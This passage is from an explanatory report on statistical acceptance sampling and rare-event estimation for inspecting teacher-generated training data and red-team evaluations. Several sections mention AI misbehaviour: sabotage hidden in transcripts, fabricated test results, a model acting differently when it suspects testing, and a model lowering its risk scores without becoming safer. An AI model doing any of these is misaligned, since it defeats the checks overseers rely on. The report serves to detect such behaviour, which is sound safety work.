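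Repeated attempts increase the chance of accepting a bad lot. Under the plan with 134 items, a lot with 5% defects has an 8% chance of acceptance. If a developer generates and inspects ten such lots, the chance that at least one passes is about 56%. After a rejection, the developer should therefore change the teacher, the prompts or the filter before trying again, and should count how many attempts a lot has taken.

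Discarding a rejected lot is the safest option for the student but can leave a gap. For instance, if the lot came from the only prompts about medical advice, the student loses what it would have learned about that subject. Discarding makes most sense when another source covers the same subject with fewer defects.

### Acceptance sampling for labelled data

In 2024, Klie and colleagues applied acceptance sampling to machine-learning data. To their knowledge, they were the first to study it for annotation, the labelling of data by people. They had found that projects often chose the size of their quality checks without statistical justification, and they compared two remedies. The first estimates the share of wrong labels with a confidence interval, a range that would contain the true value in a stated percentage of repeated samples. The second decides only whether to accept the batch, without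 estimating that share.

The main comparison used batches of 1,000. In the stricter of two settings, a good batch had 1% wrong labels and a bad one 3%, with α = 1% and β = 10%, and the confidence interval had to be accurate to within one percentage point. Sequential sampling with a cap on the number of items needed roughly half as many inspections as estimating the confidence interval, which is the basis for the reported saving of up to 50%, while ordinary single sampling plans saved less.

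They also simulated 1,000 inspections on each of two real datasets whose errors earlier researchers had counted. In CoNLL 2003, a collection of news sentences with names marked, 6.4% of the sentences contained an error. Under the strict setting, capped sequential sampling needed an average of 92 sentences to reach a decision, compared with 585 for a single plan and at least 803 for a confidence interval. Sequential sampling did less well on IMDB, a set of film reviews with an error rate of 2.0%. Under the looser setting, it needed an average of 620 reviews without a cap and 155 with one, compared with 305 for the single plan and at least 260 for a confidence interval.

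The saving depends partly on how the comparison is set up. A confidence interval tells the developer roughly how many labels are wrong, while a sampling plan gives only an accept-or-reject decision, so the two don't offer quite the same guarantee. Asking for a wider interval would have reduced the saving. The plans also assume that errors are independent and that the inspector's judgments are correct. Sequential sampling does well only when the true error rate is clearly acceptable or clearly unacceptable. The researchers derived the sample sizes mathematically and recommend trying the methods in real annotation projects.

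Teams that build training data do not seem to have taken up the method since. The *1.5-Pints Technical Report* (2024), on a small language model, describes choosing pretraining text by having two people judge a sample of 385 examples. That number comes from the standard formula for estimating a percentage to within five points at 95% confidence. A sample of that size is reasonable for comparing the general quality of different sources, but it is of little use against rare behaviour. If 0.1% of the items were defects, a sample of 385 would contain none 68% of the time.

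*AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), a paper on language-tutoring models for languages with little available text, had native speakers check 100 random items per language, which it describes as 10% of a test set and a practical compromise between effort and confidence. It calls the scores acceptable but does not state how many bad items would have led to rejection. Without a rejection threshold fixed in advance, nobody can draw an OC curve for the check or say how often it would pass bad data.

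### Two misreadings of an accepted lot

The acceptable quality level (AQL) mainly protects the producer, because it is the defect rate at which lots should nearly always pass. Its name wrongly suggests that the buyer receives lots at least that good. FAO's *Information document for the General guidelines on sampling (CXG 50-2004)*, written for the food trade, lists several ISO plans with an AQL of 1.5%. The smallest samples eight items and allows no defects, and it accepts a lot with 25% defects one time in ten. The largest allows two defects among 50 items, and it accepts a lot with about 10% defects equally often. A buyer can therefore learn very little about protection from the AQL alone.

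ISO's standard uses the AQL differently, relying on the "economic and psychological pressure" of rejected lots to keep a producer's average defect rate at or below the AQL. It limits the consumer's risk separately. Rejected lots put no such pressure on a language model, so the AQL can only work this way for generated data if rejections lead the people running the teacher model to fix it.

The other misreading is that β is the probability that an accepted lot is bad. β describes how often a bad lot passes. After inspection, the developer wants to know how often a lot that passed is bad, and this also depends on how many bad lots arrive. Take 1,000 large lots, of which 900 have 0.1% defects and 100 have 1%. Call the second group bad, and let an inspector apply the plan n = 300, c = 0 to each lot. A good lot passes with probability 0.999^300, or 74.1%, and a bad one with probability 0.99^300,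 or 4.9%. The inspector therefore accepts about 667 good lots and 5 bad ones. Bayes' rule expresses the same calculation as

P(bad | accepted) = (0.1 × 0.049) / (0.1 × 0.049 + 0.9 × 0.741) ≈ 0.7%

The consumer's risk is 4.9%, but only 0.7% of accepted lots are bad. The difference can also go the other way, as the same plan shows with other mixtures of lots:

| Share of incoming lots that are bad | Consumer's risk (β) | Share of accepted lots that are bad |
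|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.9% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 4.9% | 6.2% |
| 90% | 4.9% | 37% |

Rejections also need careful interpretation. In the first mixture, the inspector rejects about 328 lots, and 233 of them (71%) are good, so a developer who took each rejection as proof of a bad teacher would usually be wrong.

Göb, Uhlig and Colson (2024), in *Conformity assessment of processes and lots in the framework of JCGM 106:2012*, treat β and the probability that an accepted lot is bad as complementary. β is useful for designing a plan, because the developer can say in advance which defect rate would be bad. They call it "operationally useless" once the sample has been inspected, because the developer then knows only the sample result, not the lot's true defect rate. They recommend adding the second probability to the ISO standards.

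In small lots the two can differ widely. Bernburg and Klauenberg (2025), in *Plans for acceptance sampling by attributes when observations are destructive*, examined ISO's plans for isolated lots, which aim to keep the consumer's risk to about 10%. One plan takes 50 items from a lot of 90 and accepts if all are good, where 2% defects counts as bad. If every possible number of defects was equally likely beforehand, the remaining 40 items still have a 44% chance of being bad, since a single defect among them makes 2.5%. A developer can keep the sampled text, and removing it from a lot of a million would make no difference. But even in a large lot, the chance that an accepted lot is bad depends on what one believed beforehand.

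Göb and colleagues suggest estimating these prior beliefs from earlier inspections or, if there are too few, from structured interviews with experts. A developer who has inspected many lots from one teacher could use those records, but they are less relevant to a new teacher or a new set of prompts. In that case, reporting the result for several assumptions, as in the table above, is more honest.

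Klie and colleagues make a version of this mistake. They write p_a for the AQL and p_r for the tolerance limit, and say of an accepted batch that "its latent error rate is below p_a with a chance of β". In the first mixture above, with p_a = 0.1%, this would give an accepted lot a 4.9% chance of being good, when the true figure is 99.3%. Replacing "below p_a" with "above p_r" would make the sentence more plausible but still wrong, since an accepted lot has a 0.7% chance of being bad in that mixture and a 37% chance in the last one. Their equations define β correctly, so the error doesn't affect their sampling plans or sample sizes.

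## What a clean sample proves about rare behaviour

A random sample with no defects gives only an upper bound on the defect rate, which is the highest rate still reasonably compatible with finding none. For example, if a large lot has two defects in every thousand items, an inspector who reads 500 random items will find no defects more than a third of the time.

### The zero-defect bound

In a large lot with defect rate p, a random sample of n items is clean with probability (1 − p)^n, which falls as p rises. The bound is the rate at which this probability has fallen to a chosen small value β, usually 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to β and solving for p gives

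p ≤ 1 − β^(1/n)

For a clean sample of 500 items and β = 5%, the bound is 0.6%, or about one item in 167. The developer can state this bound with 95% confidence, meaning that if the true defect rate were higher, at least 95% of samples of this size would contain a defect. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the lot's defect rate is below the bound, for the same reason that β is not the probability that an accepted lot is bad.

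For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the bound is about −ln β / n. With β = 5%, the numerator is 2.996, and the rounded bound, 3/n, is called the rule of three. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which evaluates language models on school mathematics, reports a bound of 5.3 failures per million for models with no failures in an evaluation of one million samples. The rule of three would give 3 per million at 95% confidence. The reported bound is higher because it corresponds to 99.5% confidence, which requires a larger numerator.

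Solving for n instead gives the number of clean items a developer needs to rule out a given rate:

| Defect rate to rule out | Clean items for 95% confidence | Clean items for 99% confidence | Chance that 300 items are clean at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 4.9% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 74% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 | 97% |
| One in a million | about 3.0 million | about 4.6 million | 99.97% |

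The plan n = 300, c = 0 is therefore a good test for a defect rate of 1% but a poor one for 0.1%, the rate in the example of a million items.

Small clean samples can also create a false pattern. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes an experiment on how models respond when software tools fail at random. At the three lowest failure rates, 0.1% and below, each of the 90 test cells had 50 trials, and none recorded a failure. At a rate of 0.1%, a cell with 50 trials has a 95% chance of recording no failures. On a graph, the effect under study would seem to vanish at low rates, but the failures that might have provoked it never happened. A developer who reads 50 items from each of 30 prompt sets and finds them all clean could be misled in the same way.

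### How far a clean result should change a belief

The bound doesn't tell a developer how much more to trust a lot after a clean sample. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, answers this question for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Kaur compares two hypotheses. Either the harm rate is some unacceptable value p_u, or it is a fraction r of that value, which would be acceptable. Kaur then weighs a clean result by its likelihood ratio, the same bad-to-good ratio that sequential sampling updates after each item:

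Λ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − r × p_u)]^n

Multiplying the earlier odds of the high rate by Λ gives the new odds. A Λ of 1 means the result is no evidence, and a Λ near 0 means strong evidence for the lower rate.

Kaur's main example uses r = 0.5 and 520 prompts, the size of the public test suite AdvBench. If harm rates of 1% and 0.5% are considered equally likely before the test, a clean result has a Λ of 0.07 and lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If the two rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ is 0.77 and the probability of the higher rate falls only to 44%.

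To bring Λ down to a target τ, a tester needs about −ln τ / [p_u × (1 − r)] clean trials. Kaur assumes that a tester can feasibly run at most 100,000 independent trials and that a result must at least halve the odds to be informative. Under those assumptions, no feasible clean result is informative about harm rates below about 14 per million. Kaur argues that for harms this rare, developers should stop asking for larger test sets and rely on other kinds of evidence.

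That boundary depends on its assumptions. Ten times as many trials would lower it tenfold, and a developer could use a cheap automatic judge to check a million items. Distinguishing a rate from half that rate also takes a large sample. If the alternative is a defect-free lot, r is 0 and the required sample is half as large.

The target τ can be set by comparing the harm from the two possible mistakes. Suppose that training on a bad lot would do 100 times as much harm as rejecting a good one, and that the developer starts with even odds that the lot is bad. Accepting the lot then makes sense only if a clean sample lowers those odds to 1 in 100. By Kaur's figures, this takes 915 items at a rate of 1%, 9,204 at 0.1% and 92,097 at 0.01%, about three times the samples needed for 95% confidence.

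Finding one harmful answer can be much more informative than finding none. If the harm rate is either 0.01% or 0.005%, one harmful answer in 520 trials nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate, while a clean result lowers them by less than 3%. Kaur adds that the order reverses for common harms, and that when the rates compared are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result carries 1.4 times the evidence of one harmful answer. Both results favour the lower rate in that case, because 520 trials should produce about five harmful answers at 1% and two or three at 0.5%.

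Kaur then applied the arithmetic to eight test suites, the largest with 2,100 prompts. Seven are big enough that a model with a harm rate of 1% would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. None is big enough for a harm rate of 0.1%. A model with that rate would give no harmful answers on AdvBench 59% of the time, and none on the largest suite 12% of the time. Comparing two models is harder than bounding the harm rate of one. If their rates are 1% and 0.5%, the chance of detecting the difference is between 15% and 59%, depending on the suite. An 80% chance would require about 3,700 prompts per model.

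Kaur took only the number of prompts from each suite and assumed the harm rates. The suites also measure different things, as Kaur acknowledges. XSTest checks whether models refuse safe requests, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice quiz. The audit is therefore good evidence that the suites are too small for rare harms, but it doesn't show how well their prompts provoke harm.

A skilled search can provide more evidence than a fixed list of prompts. Kaur imagines a red-teaming campaign with a 90% chance of drawing out the harm from an unsafe model and a 10% chance from an acceptable one. If the campaign finds no harm, Λ is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, which is as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. The whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because each prompt builds on the last. Testers would have to measure both percentages on models they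 already know to be unsafe or acceptable, and Kaur found that laboratories almost never report even the percentage for unsafe models.

### Testing a model and sampling a dataset

The same formulas apply to training data, but a dataset is easier to sample properly than a model's behaviour. Someone has to write the test prompts for a model, and its users will send different ones. Kaur points out that a clean result on one set of prompts puts no limit on the harm rate for another unless something links the two. Kaur compared two test suites, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Those queries represent ordinary use, so the suites might still resemble real attacks. An inspector of training data avoids this problem by sampling at random from the items the student will train on.

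A model's answers to the same prompt also vary. Kaur cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports that the model gave a response more harmful than a reference refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. The testers drew five responses per prompt, but the card doesn't give the total number of harmful responses, so readers can't calculate the rate per response. In a dataset the responses are already fixed, and an inspector can count the harmful ones.

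A model may behave differently if it infers that it is being tested, which makes a clean test result weaker evidence. Stored text doesn't change when it is inspected, so a sample shows what the teacher wrote even if the teacher suspected a test at the time. However, a clean sample bounds the rate of unsafe text only in the lot it came from. It doesn't bound what the teacher would write in response to new prompts, or how a student trained on the lot will behave.

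### From one item to many uses

A failure that is rare in any one use can be likely over many uses. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) gives this as a reason to estimate the probability of harmful outputs as rare as one in a billion, which are too rare to measure feasibly by plain sampling. If each use fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in B uses is 1 − (1 − p)^B. After 3,000 clean tests, the 95% upper bound on p is about 0.1%, so the chance of at least one failure in the next 1,000 uses could be as high as 63%. To keep that chance below 1% with 95% confidence, a tester needs about 300 clean tests for every future use, or 300,000 for 1,000 uses.

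For a task with several steps, the risk also depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses an earlier test of two Gemini 1.0 models on a task with four milestones. The testers had started each model ten times from a prepared state before each milestone, and all 40 attempts failed. From these results, the paper calculates how many further attempts an agent could make before its chance of finishing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The limit is 169 attempts (185 by a computer-assisted proof) if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

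The gap is so wide because an agent that loses all its progress has to pass all four milestones in a row. If p is the chance of passing one milestone, the chance of passing four in a row is p^4, and the risk over B attempts is roughly B × p^4. An agent that keeps its progress needs only four successes anywhere among its attempts. When success is rare, its risk is roughly (B × p)^4 / 24, which grows with the fourth power of B.

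Both results assume that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in real use than from the prepared states. The test can't check this, and Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier work in which milestone tests underestimated success on whole tasks. A student model's rate of misbehaviour may also be higher or lower than the defect rate of its training data.

### When the tolerance is a number of defects

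A bound on the defect rate also allows more defects in a larger lot. After 3,000 clean items the bound is 0.1%, which allows up to 1,000 defects in a lot of 1 million and up to 10,000 in a lot of 10 million. Some experiments suggest that the harm to the student depends on the number of bad examples it trains on rather than their share. If so, the developer should set the tolerance as a number of defects, D.

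An inspector who reads n of the N items in a lot has a probability of n/N of reading any particular defect. Each defect therefore escapes with probability 1 − n/N, and all D escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^D. Setting this equal to β gives the fraction of the lot to inspect:

n/N = 1 − β^(1/D)

For D = 250 and β = 5%, the fraction is 1.2%, whatever the size of the lot.

| Defects to detect (D) | Share of the lot to inspect | Items in a lot of 1 million | Items in a lot of 10 million |
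|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 950,000 | 9,500,000 |
| 10 | 26% | 259,000 | 2,590,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 29,500 | 295,000 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 11,900 | 119,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 2,990 | 29,900 |

If the tolerance is a maximum number of unsafe examples, the sample has to grow in proportion to the lot, which isn't true if the tolerance is a rate. The old industrial habit of inspecting a fixed percentage is therefore the right rule in that case.

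With fewer than about ten defects, sampling saves little, and the developer may as well inspect every transcript. People could not carefully read 119,000 long transcripts, but a strong model acting as judge might be able to.

### The same formula in nuclear inspection

Nuclear inspectors plan their samples this way. IAEA (1982), a manual of the International Atomic Energy Agency, covers the possibility that a plant's records conceal missing uranium or plutonium. The agency sets a goal amount, M, whose loss the inspection should detect. A diverter who wants to falsify as few containers as possible will empty each one they take from, so if the average container holds an amount x, removing M creates M/x defects. Inspectors check N × (1 − β^(x/M)) containers, which is the formula above with D = M/x. A single defect in the sample counts as detection.

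In the manual's first example, a store has 12,000 containers with 20 kg of uranium each, and the goal amount is 1,500 kg. A diverter would have to falsify 75 containers, so the inspectors check 470 of them, or 3.9%. In another example, 360 containers hold 0.375 kg of plutonium each and the goal amount is 8 kg. About 21 containers would have to be falsified, so the inspectors check 48, or 13%. The formula slightly overstates the sample size needed because it treats each falsified container's chance of being missed as independent of the others. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that an exact calculation reduces the sample by at most three items in any case relevant to the agency.

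A diverter could also spread the theft over several stores. The manual gives an example in which the diverter takes 400 kg from one store, 1,000 kg from a second and 100 kg from a third. The inspectors' chances of missing the theft at each store are 45%, 14% and 81% respectively, so their chance of missing it at all three is the product, 4.9%. The chance of missing the theft entirely stays at or below about 5% however the diverter divides the 1,500 kg.

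Proportional sampling works well for setting an upper limit on the total number of defects in a training set built from many teachers and prompt sets. If the set contains 250 defects and inspectors read 1.2% of each source, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one, however unevenly the defects are spread across the sources. Proportional sampling is a poor way to judge a small source on its own.

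The agency also plans for a diverter who takes only part of each container's contents. A crude check, such as tipping a container to judge its weight, could miss this, so inspectors measure a second sample precisely. In the uranium example, a diverter who takes a fifth of each container's contents has to tamper with 375 containers instead of 75, so a precise sample of 96 is enough. Subtle defects in text may not allow a smaller sample, because a well-hidden act of sabotage could teach a student as much as an obvious one. If 250 subtle defects do as much harm as 250 blatant ones, a careful inspector would need the full 1.2% sample.

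The goal amount is the hardest number to carry over to training data. The agency sets it before sampling begins, but a developer has to estimate D from training experiments, and D may differ between student models and between kinds of defect.

### Several kinds of defect, and kinds nobody has seen

A developer usually checks for several unacceptable behaviours. If the sample contains none of them, the rule of three needs no adjustment, because it bounds the share of items with any of the behaviours, and no single behaviour can be more common than all of them together. It is harder to bound the behaviours missing from the sample when others on the list do appear.

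The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing β by the number of types on the list, T. The chance that at least one type is more common than its bound and still stays out of the sample is then at most T × β/T, which is β. The bound for every unseen type becomes about

ln(T/β) / n

With 20 types and β = 5%, the numerator is 6.0, so the developer needs a sample twice as large as for one type. With 1,000 types, the numerator rises only to 9.9.

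Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, study the rate of the most common type missing from a sample. They warn against correcting only for the unseen types. Suppose 18 of 20 listed types appear in a sample of 3,000 items. The Bonferroni bound on the other two, with T = 20, is 0.20%. Using T = 2 would give 0.12%, which is too optimistic because the two types were not picked in advance and any of the 20 could have been missed by chance. For large samples, they derive a valid bound that replaces T with a number estimated from how often each type appeared. This number is usually much smaller than T when many types have appeared.

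If the list of defect types has no end, the Bonferroni bound is useless, and Colombi and colleagues prove that no useful bound can depend on the sample size alone. If a lot had 100,000 types of defect, each present in 1% of items, a sample of 1,000 would almost certainly include any given type but would miss about four types on average. With more types, even a much larger sample would miss some. But the sample would also contain many defects, so a bound that uses the observed counts can still work. Colombi and colleagues construct one under a mild assumption about how common the types are in total.

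They also turn their bounds into a stopping rule. The inspector chooses the lowest rate that matters and keeps sampling until the bound on the most common unseen type's rate falls below it. In their tests, the rule stayed reliable when errors in the data created many spurious rare types, as an LLM judge's false alarms might.

These bounds apply only to types of unsafe behaviour that inspectors would recognise. An inspector working from a written list may pass an unlisted form of sabotage, and a clean sample then gives no upper bound on how common that sabotage is. Asking inspectors to report anything that looks wrong extends the bounds to unlisted behaviour they would notice.

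## Finding behaviour too rare for random sampling

To rule out a defect rate of one in a million, an inspector needs about 3 million clean random items. Four other approaches can require far fewer inspections because each uses extra information: how close each item came to being a defect, where defects are likely to be, how a worse-behaved version of the teacher writes, or how fast the highest risk scores climb as the sample grows. Each relies on an assumption that the inspector often can't check from the sample.

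The methods available also depend on whether the developer is studying a finished dataset or the teacher model that generated it. The dataset holds a fixed number of defects, and an inspector can only choose which items to read. To estimate a teacher's rate of misbehaviour, a developer can draw new outputs at will, alter the model and look up the probability of every token. That rate gives only the expected number of defects in a dataset. If a teacher misbehaves once in 100,000 outputs, a lot of a million will contain 10 defects on average, but any one lot will usually contain between 4 and 16.

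### Measured scores in place of pass or fail

In a variables plan, the inspector measures each sampled item on a continuous scale. Suppose a judge gives every transcript a risk score, and a score above a limit U counts as a defect. The inspector calculates the sample's mean score x̄ and standard deviation s, and accepts the lot if

(U − x̄) / s ≥ k

The left side is the distance from the mean to the limit, in standard deviations. If the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), this distance determines the defect rate. A limit 2.33 standard deviations above the mean leaves 1% of items beyond it, and a limit 1.64 above leaves 5%. Call these distances z₁ for the AQL and z₂ for the tolerance limit, and let z_α and z_β be the distances that leave shares α and β. Then

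k = (z_α × z₂ + z_β × z₁) / (z_α + z_β)

n = [(z_α + z_β) / (z₁ − z₂)]² × (1 + k²/2)

For an AQL of 1%, a tolerance limit of 5%, α = 5% and β = 10%, k is 1.94 and n is 54. If the 54 scores have a mean of 2.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and U is 3, the mean is 1.8 standard deviations below U. This distance is less than k, so the inspector rejects the lot, even if every item in the sample was good.

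| Defect rates to tell apart | Items for a pass-or-fail plan | Items for a variables plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 5% | 132 | 54 |
| 0.01% and 0.05% | about 13,400 | 329 |

The saving is greatest for rare defects, but the plan also relies most on the bell curve there, because it extends the curve to scores that appear rarely or never in the sample. Suppose 99.9% of a lot's scores follow a bell curve with a mean four standard deviations below the limit U, and the other 0.1% come from sabotaged transcripts with much higher scores. The defect rate is twice the tolerance limit of 0.05%, but a sample of 329 contains no sabotage 72% of the time, and the inspector then almost always accepts the lot.

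Scores from real classifiers often have tails that are hard to fit. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, scored 30,000 completions from each of four open models with Detoxify, a toxicity classifier whose scores run from 0 to 1. Clearly toxic text clustered near 1. The standard curve for extreme scores fitted badly for three of the four models and made the tails look heavy, as if very high scores were fairly common. When Zhou converted the scores to log-odds, which have no upper limit, and fitted only the top 1%, the curve fitted all four models well and the tails looked light.

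Many judges don't give continuous scores. LLM-jp-4's judge used five grades, and most answers got full marks on everything, so the scores wouldn't fit a bell curve. A variables plan also assumes that the score measures the defect. Sabotage that the judge doesn't detect gets an ordinary score, so no formula applied to the scores will reveal it.

### Reading suspect groups more heavily

Stratified sampling divides the lot into groups, or strata, and samples each one at random. The inspector can read a larger share of the suspect groups and correct for this afterwards. If group h has N_h of the lot's N items and its sample has defect rate p_h, the estimate for the lot is

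p = Σ (N_h / N) × p_h

In the lot of a million items with 1,000 defects, suppose a classifier that takes little compute marks 10,000 items as suspect, and these contain 800 of the defects. The inspector reads 162 suspect items and finds 13 defects, about the expected number, then reads 838 of the others and finds none. Weighting each group's defect rate by its share of the lot gives an estimate of 0.01 × 13/162 + 0.99 × 0, or 0.08%, close to the true 0.1%. Without the weights, 13 defects in 1,000 items would give an estimate of 1.3%.

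That split between the groups gives the most precise estimate for 1,000 inspections, about as precise as a random sample of 3,500. Most of the inspections go to the group that looks safe, because it is so large that a small error in its estimated defect rate has a big effect on the total. The 838 clean items in this example are compatible with up to about 3,500 defects in that group.

If the inspector samples every group at random, a poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. An inspector who skips the "safe" group has to assume that it contains no defects.

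*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* describes a way to learn where failures are concentrated. A small set of inputs caused a disproportionate share of the errors on versions of a school mathematics benchmark with changed details. The researchers repeatedly shifted their sampling towards such inputs and then reweighted the results. Models that all scored above 99.9% differed by a factor of up to 2.4 in their estimated failure rates.

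### Drawing from a model that misbehaves more often

Importance sampling applies the same correction to single outputs. The developer draws k outputs from an altered model in which the defect is common, and gives each defective output x a weight equal to its probability under the original teacher, p(x), divided by its probability under the altered model, q(x). With h(x) = 1 for a defect and 0 otherwise, the estimated rate is

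(1/k) × Σ h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

Suppose the teacher writes one particular fake test result with probability 0.01%, and the altered model writes it with probability 20%. Each fake then has a weight of 0.01% / 20%, or 0.0005. If 100 of 500 draws from the altered model contain the fake, the estimate of the teacher's rate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500, or 0.01%. If the developer instead took 500 draws from the original teacher, they would see no fakes 95% of the time.

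The altered model must be able to produce every kind of defect the teacher can. If half of the teacher's fakes involve deleting a test and the altered model never deletes tests, the estimate will be about half the true rate, and the sample will contain no sign of the error.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested the method on 313 harmful questions and five safety-trained models. They made unsafe versions of the models by steering (adding a fixed vector to a model's internal activations) and blended these with the originals to keep the two distributions close. Estimates from 1,000 draws per question generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary draws, and the overall saving was 10- to 20-fold. But the comparison excluded every question for which the ordinary draws produced no harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, that was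 82% of the questions, so the test provides the least evidence about the rarest behaviour.

They also found that how often a teacher gives harmful answers depends heavily on how the question is worded. When they had another model write 25 paraphrases of a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% for the worst paraphrase.

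Long transcripts are harder, because the weight is the product of a probability ratio for every token. If the altered model makes each of 1,000 tokens just 1% more probable, the weight is about 1/21,000. Small differences between transcripts produce very large differences in weight, and a few draws can dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues tested only single replies from models that don't reason at length before answering.

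*Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* (Pernice and Aranguri) blends a model with a version whose tendency to refuse has been removed, measures how often several blends comply with a harmful request, and extrapolates to the original model. The logarithm of the compliance rate fell roughly in a straight line as the original's share of the blend rose. For example, if a blend with 50% of the original complies 10% of the time and one with 70% complies 1% of the time, extending the line gives a rate of 0.03% for the original. The 30-fold saving in rollouts is for separating prompts that the model would answer at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it never answered. That is easier than estimating the rate, and the straight line is only an observed pattern.

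Splitting methods break a rare event into less rare stages. If 10% of prompts pass a first severity threshold, 10% of similar prompts that also pass it reach a second, and 10% of those reach a third, the overall probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used this method to estimate how often models write extremely long or repetitive answers, with as few as 200 evaluations. They generated artificial prompts from a known distribution and warn that the results don't estimate how common the behaviour is in real use.

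*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) instead applies splitting to half-written responses, giving more of the sampling budget to those whose internal activations suggest they are heading for the rare event. Both methods need a way to measure progress towards that event. Length works when the event is an overlong answer, but a single act of sabotage may have no such measure.

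### PosteriorBench

The altered model is the weak point of importance sampling, and *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) tested how well current methods can build one. The researchers had a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, write 50 million short responses to each of 20 real user prompts. From these billion responses they made 21 tasks, each pairing a prompt with a behaviour that software can detect, such as swearing or using a Chinese character. The behaviours' natural rates ranged from about one in 100,000 responses to one in ten.

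A method could use only pass-or-fail labels and had to produce a sampler that shows the behaviour at least 10% of the time. Xun and colleagues then compared the sampler's examples with the model's own using two Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how much two distributions differ and equal 0 when the distributions match. One rises if the sampler misses forms of the behaviour that the model produces, and the other rises if the sampler produces forms the model would hardly ever write.

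The low-compute methods were steering, a fixed instruction to show the behaviour, and system prompts written by another language model, used singly or in mixtures. They stopped improving after about 100,000 inferences (responses generated or scored), while still far from the genuine distribution. Plain fine-tuning on genuine examples matched them after about a million inferences and kept improving. None of the five more elaborate training methods was more efficient.

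In one swearing task, the best single prompt scored about 25 on both divergences, which compare only responses that contain swearing. This means, roughly, that a typical genuine example was e²⁵, or 70 billion, times rarer among the sampler's swearing responses than among the model's own. Steering scored close to 50 and produced gibberish with a swear word in it. Fine-tuning scored 3 to 4 but took 3.7 million inferences. That many ordinary responses would contain about 200 genuine examples at the behaviour's natural rate, so fine-tuning saves little computation compared with random sampling.

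Samplers with lower divergences also gave more accurate estimates of the behaviour's rate. The low-compute methods did no better on models of around 30 billion parameters, and all the methods did worse on two behaviours that needed an LLM judge and longer responses. For one of these, encouraging a user towards suicide, even an explicit instruction never reached the 10% threshold. Blending the sampler with the original model, as Angell and colleagues do, improved every method it was tested with but did not eliminate the gap.

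### Forecasting from the highest scores

Extreme-value methods use the highest scores in a small sample to predict the highest scores in a much larger one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied them to the prompts most likely to make a model misbehave. The forecast has four steps:

1. For each of m test prompts, measure the probability p that the model misbehaves.
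2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating them to the logarithm of their rarity. The highest score counts as a one-in-(m + 1) event, the second highest as two in (m + 1), and so on.
4. Extend the line to the rarity of interest.

Suppose the line passes through ψ = −2 (a misbehaviour probability of 0.06%) for the riskiest prompt in a hundred and ψ = −1.5 (1.1%) for the riskiest in a thousand. Each tenfold increase in prompts adds 0.5 to ψ, so the forecast for the riskiest in 100,000 is ψ = −0.5, or a probability of 19%.

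Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances. Using samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest probability of one specific harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Fitting the whole distribution predicted its tail less accurately than fitting the tail alone, which is also evidence against variables plans.

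In a follow-up paper, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) note that the forecast is accurate only if the line stays straight far beyond the sample and the sample includes the kinds of prompt that turn out riskiest. They tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, scoring each by the probability that the reply begins with an offensive word. It underestimated the worst case for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. To fix this, they fine-tune the model until the forecast becomes accurate, but they warn that a model might lower its risk scores without becoming safer.

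Angell and colleagues report that risk estimates for 30% of a set of paraphrased questions predicted the worst case in the other 70%. This was an easier test because the split was random, so paraphrases of the same question could end up in both groups, and because the second group was little more than twice as large as the first.

Small samples are also a problem, because only the few highest observations inform the fit, as *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) explains. In Zhou's pilot with 2,000 prompts, only 100 scores lay above the threshold, and adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to make the tail much heavier. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was one-thirtieth as large.

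For a fixed dataset, forecasting is useful only if calculating the score for every item is impractical. Otherwise, a developer can score every item and look directly at those with the highest scores.

### Bounds from the model's own probabilities

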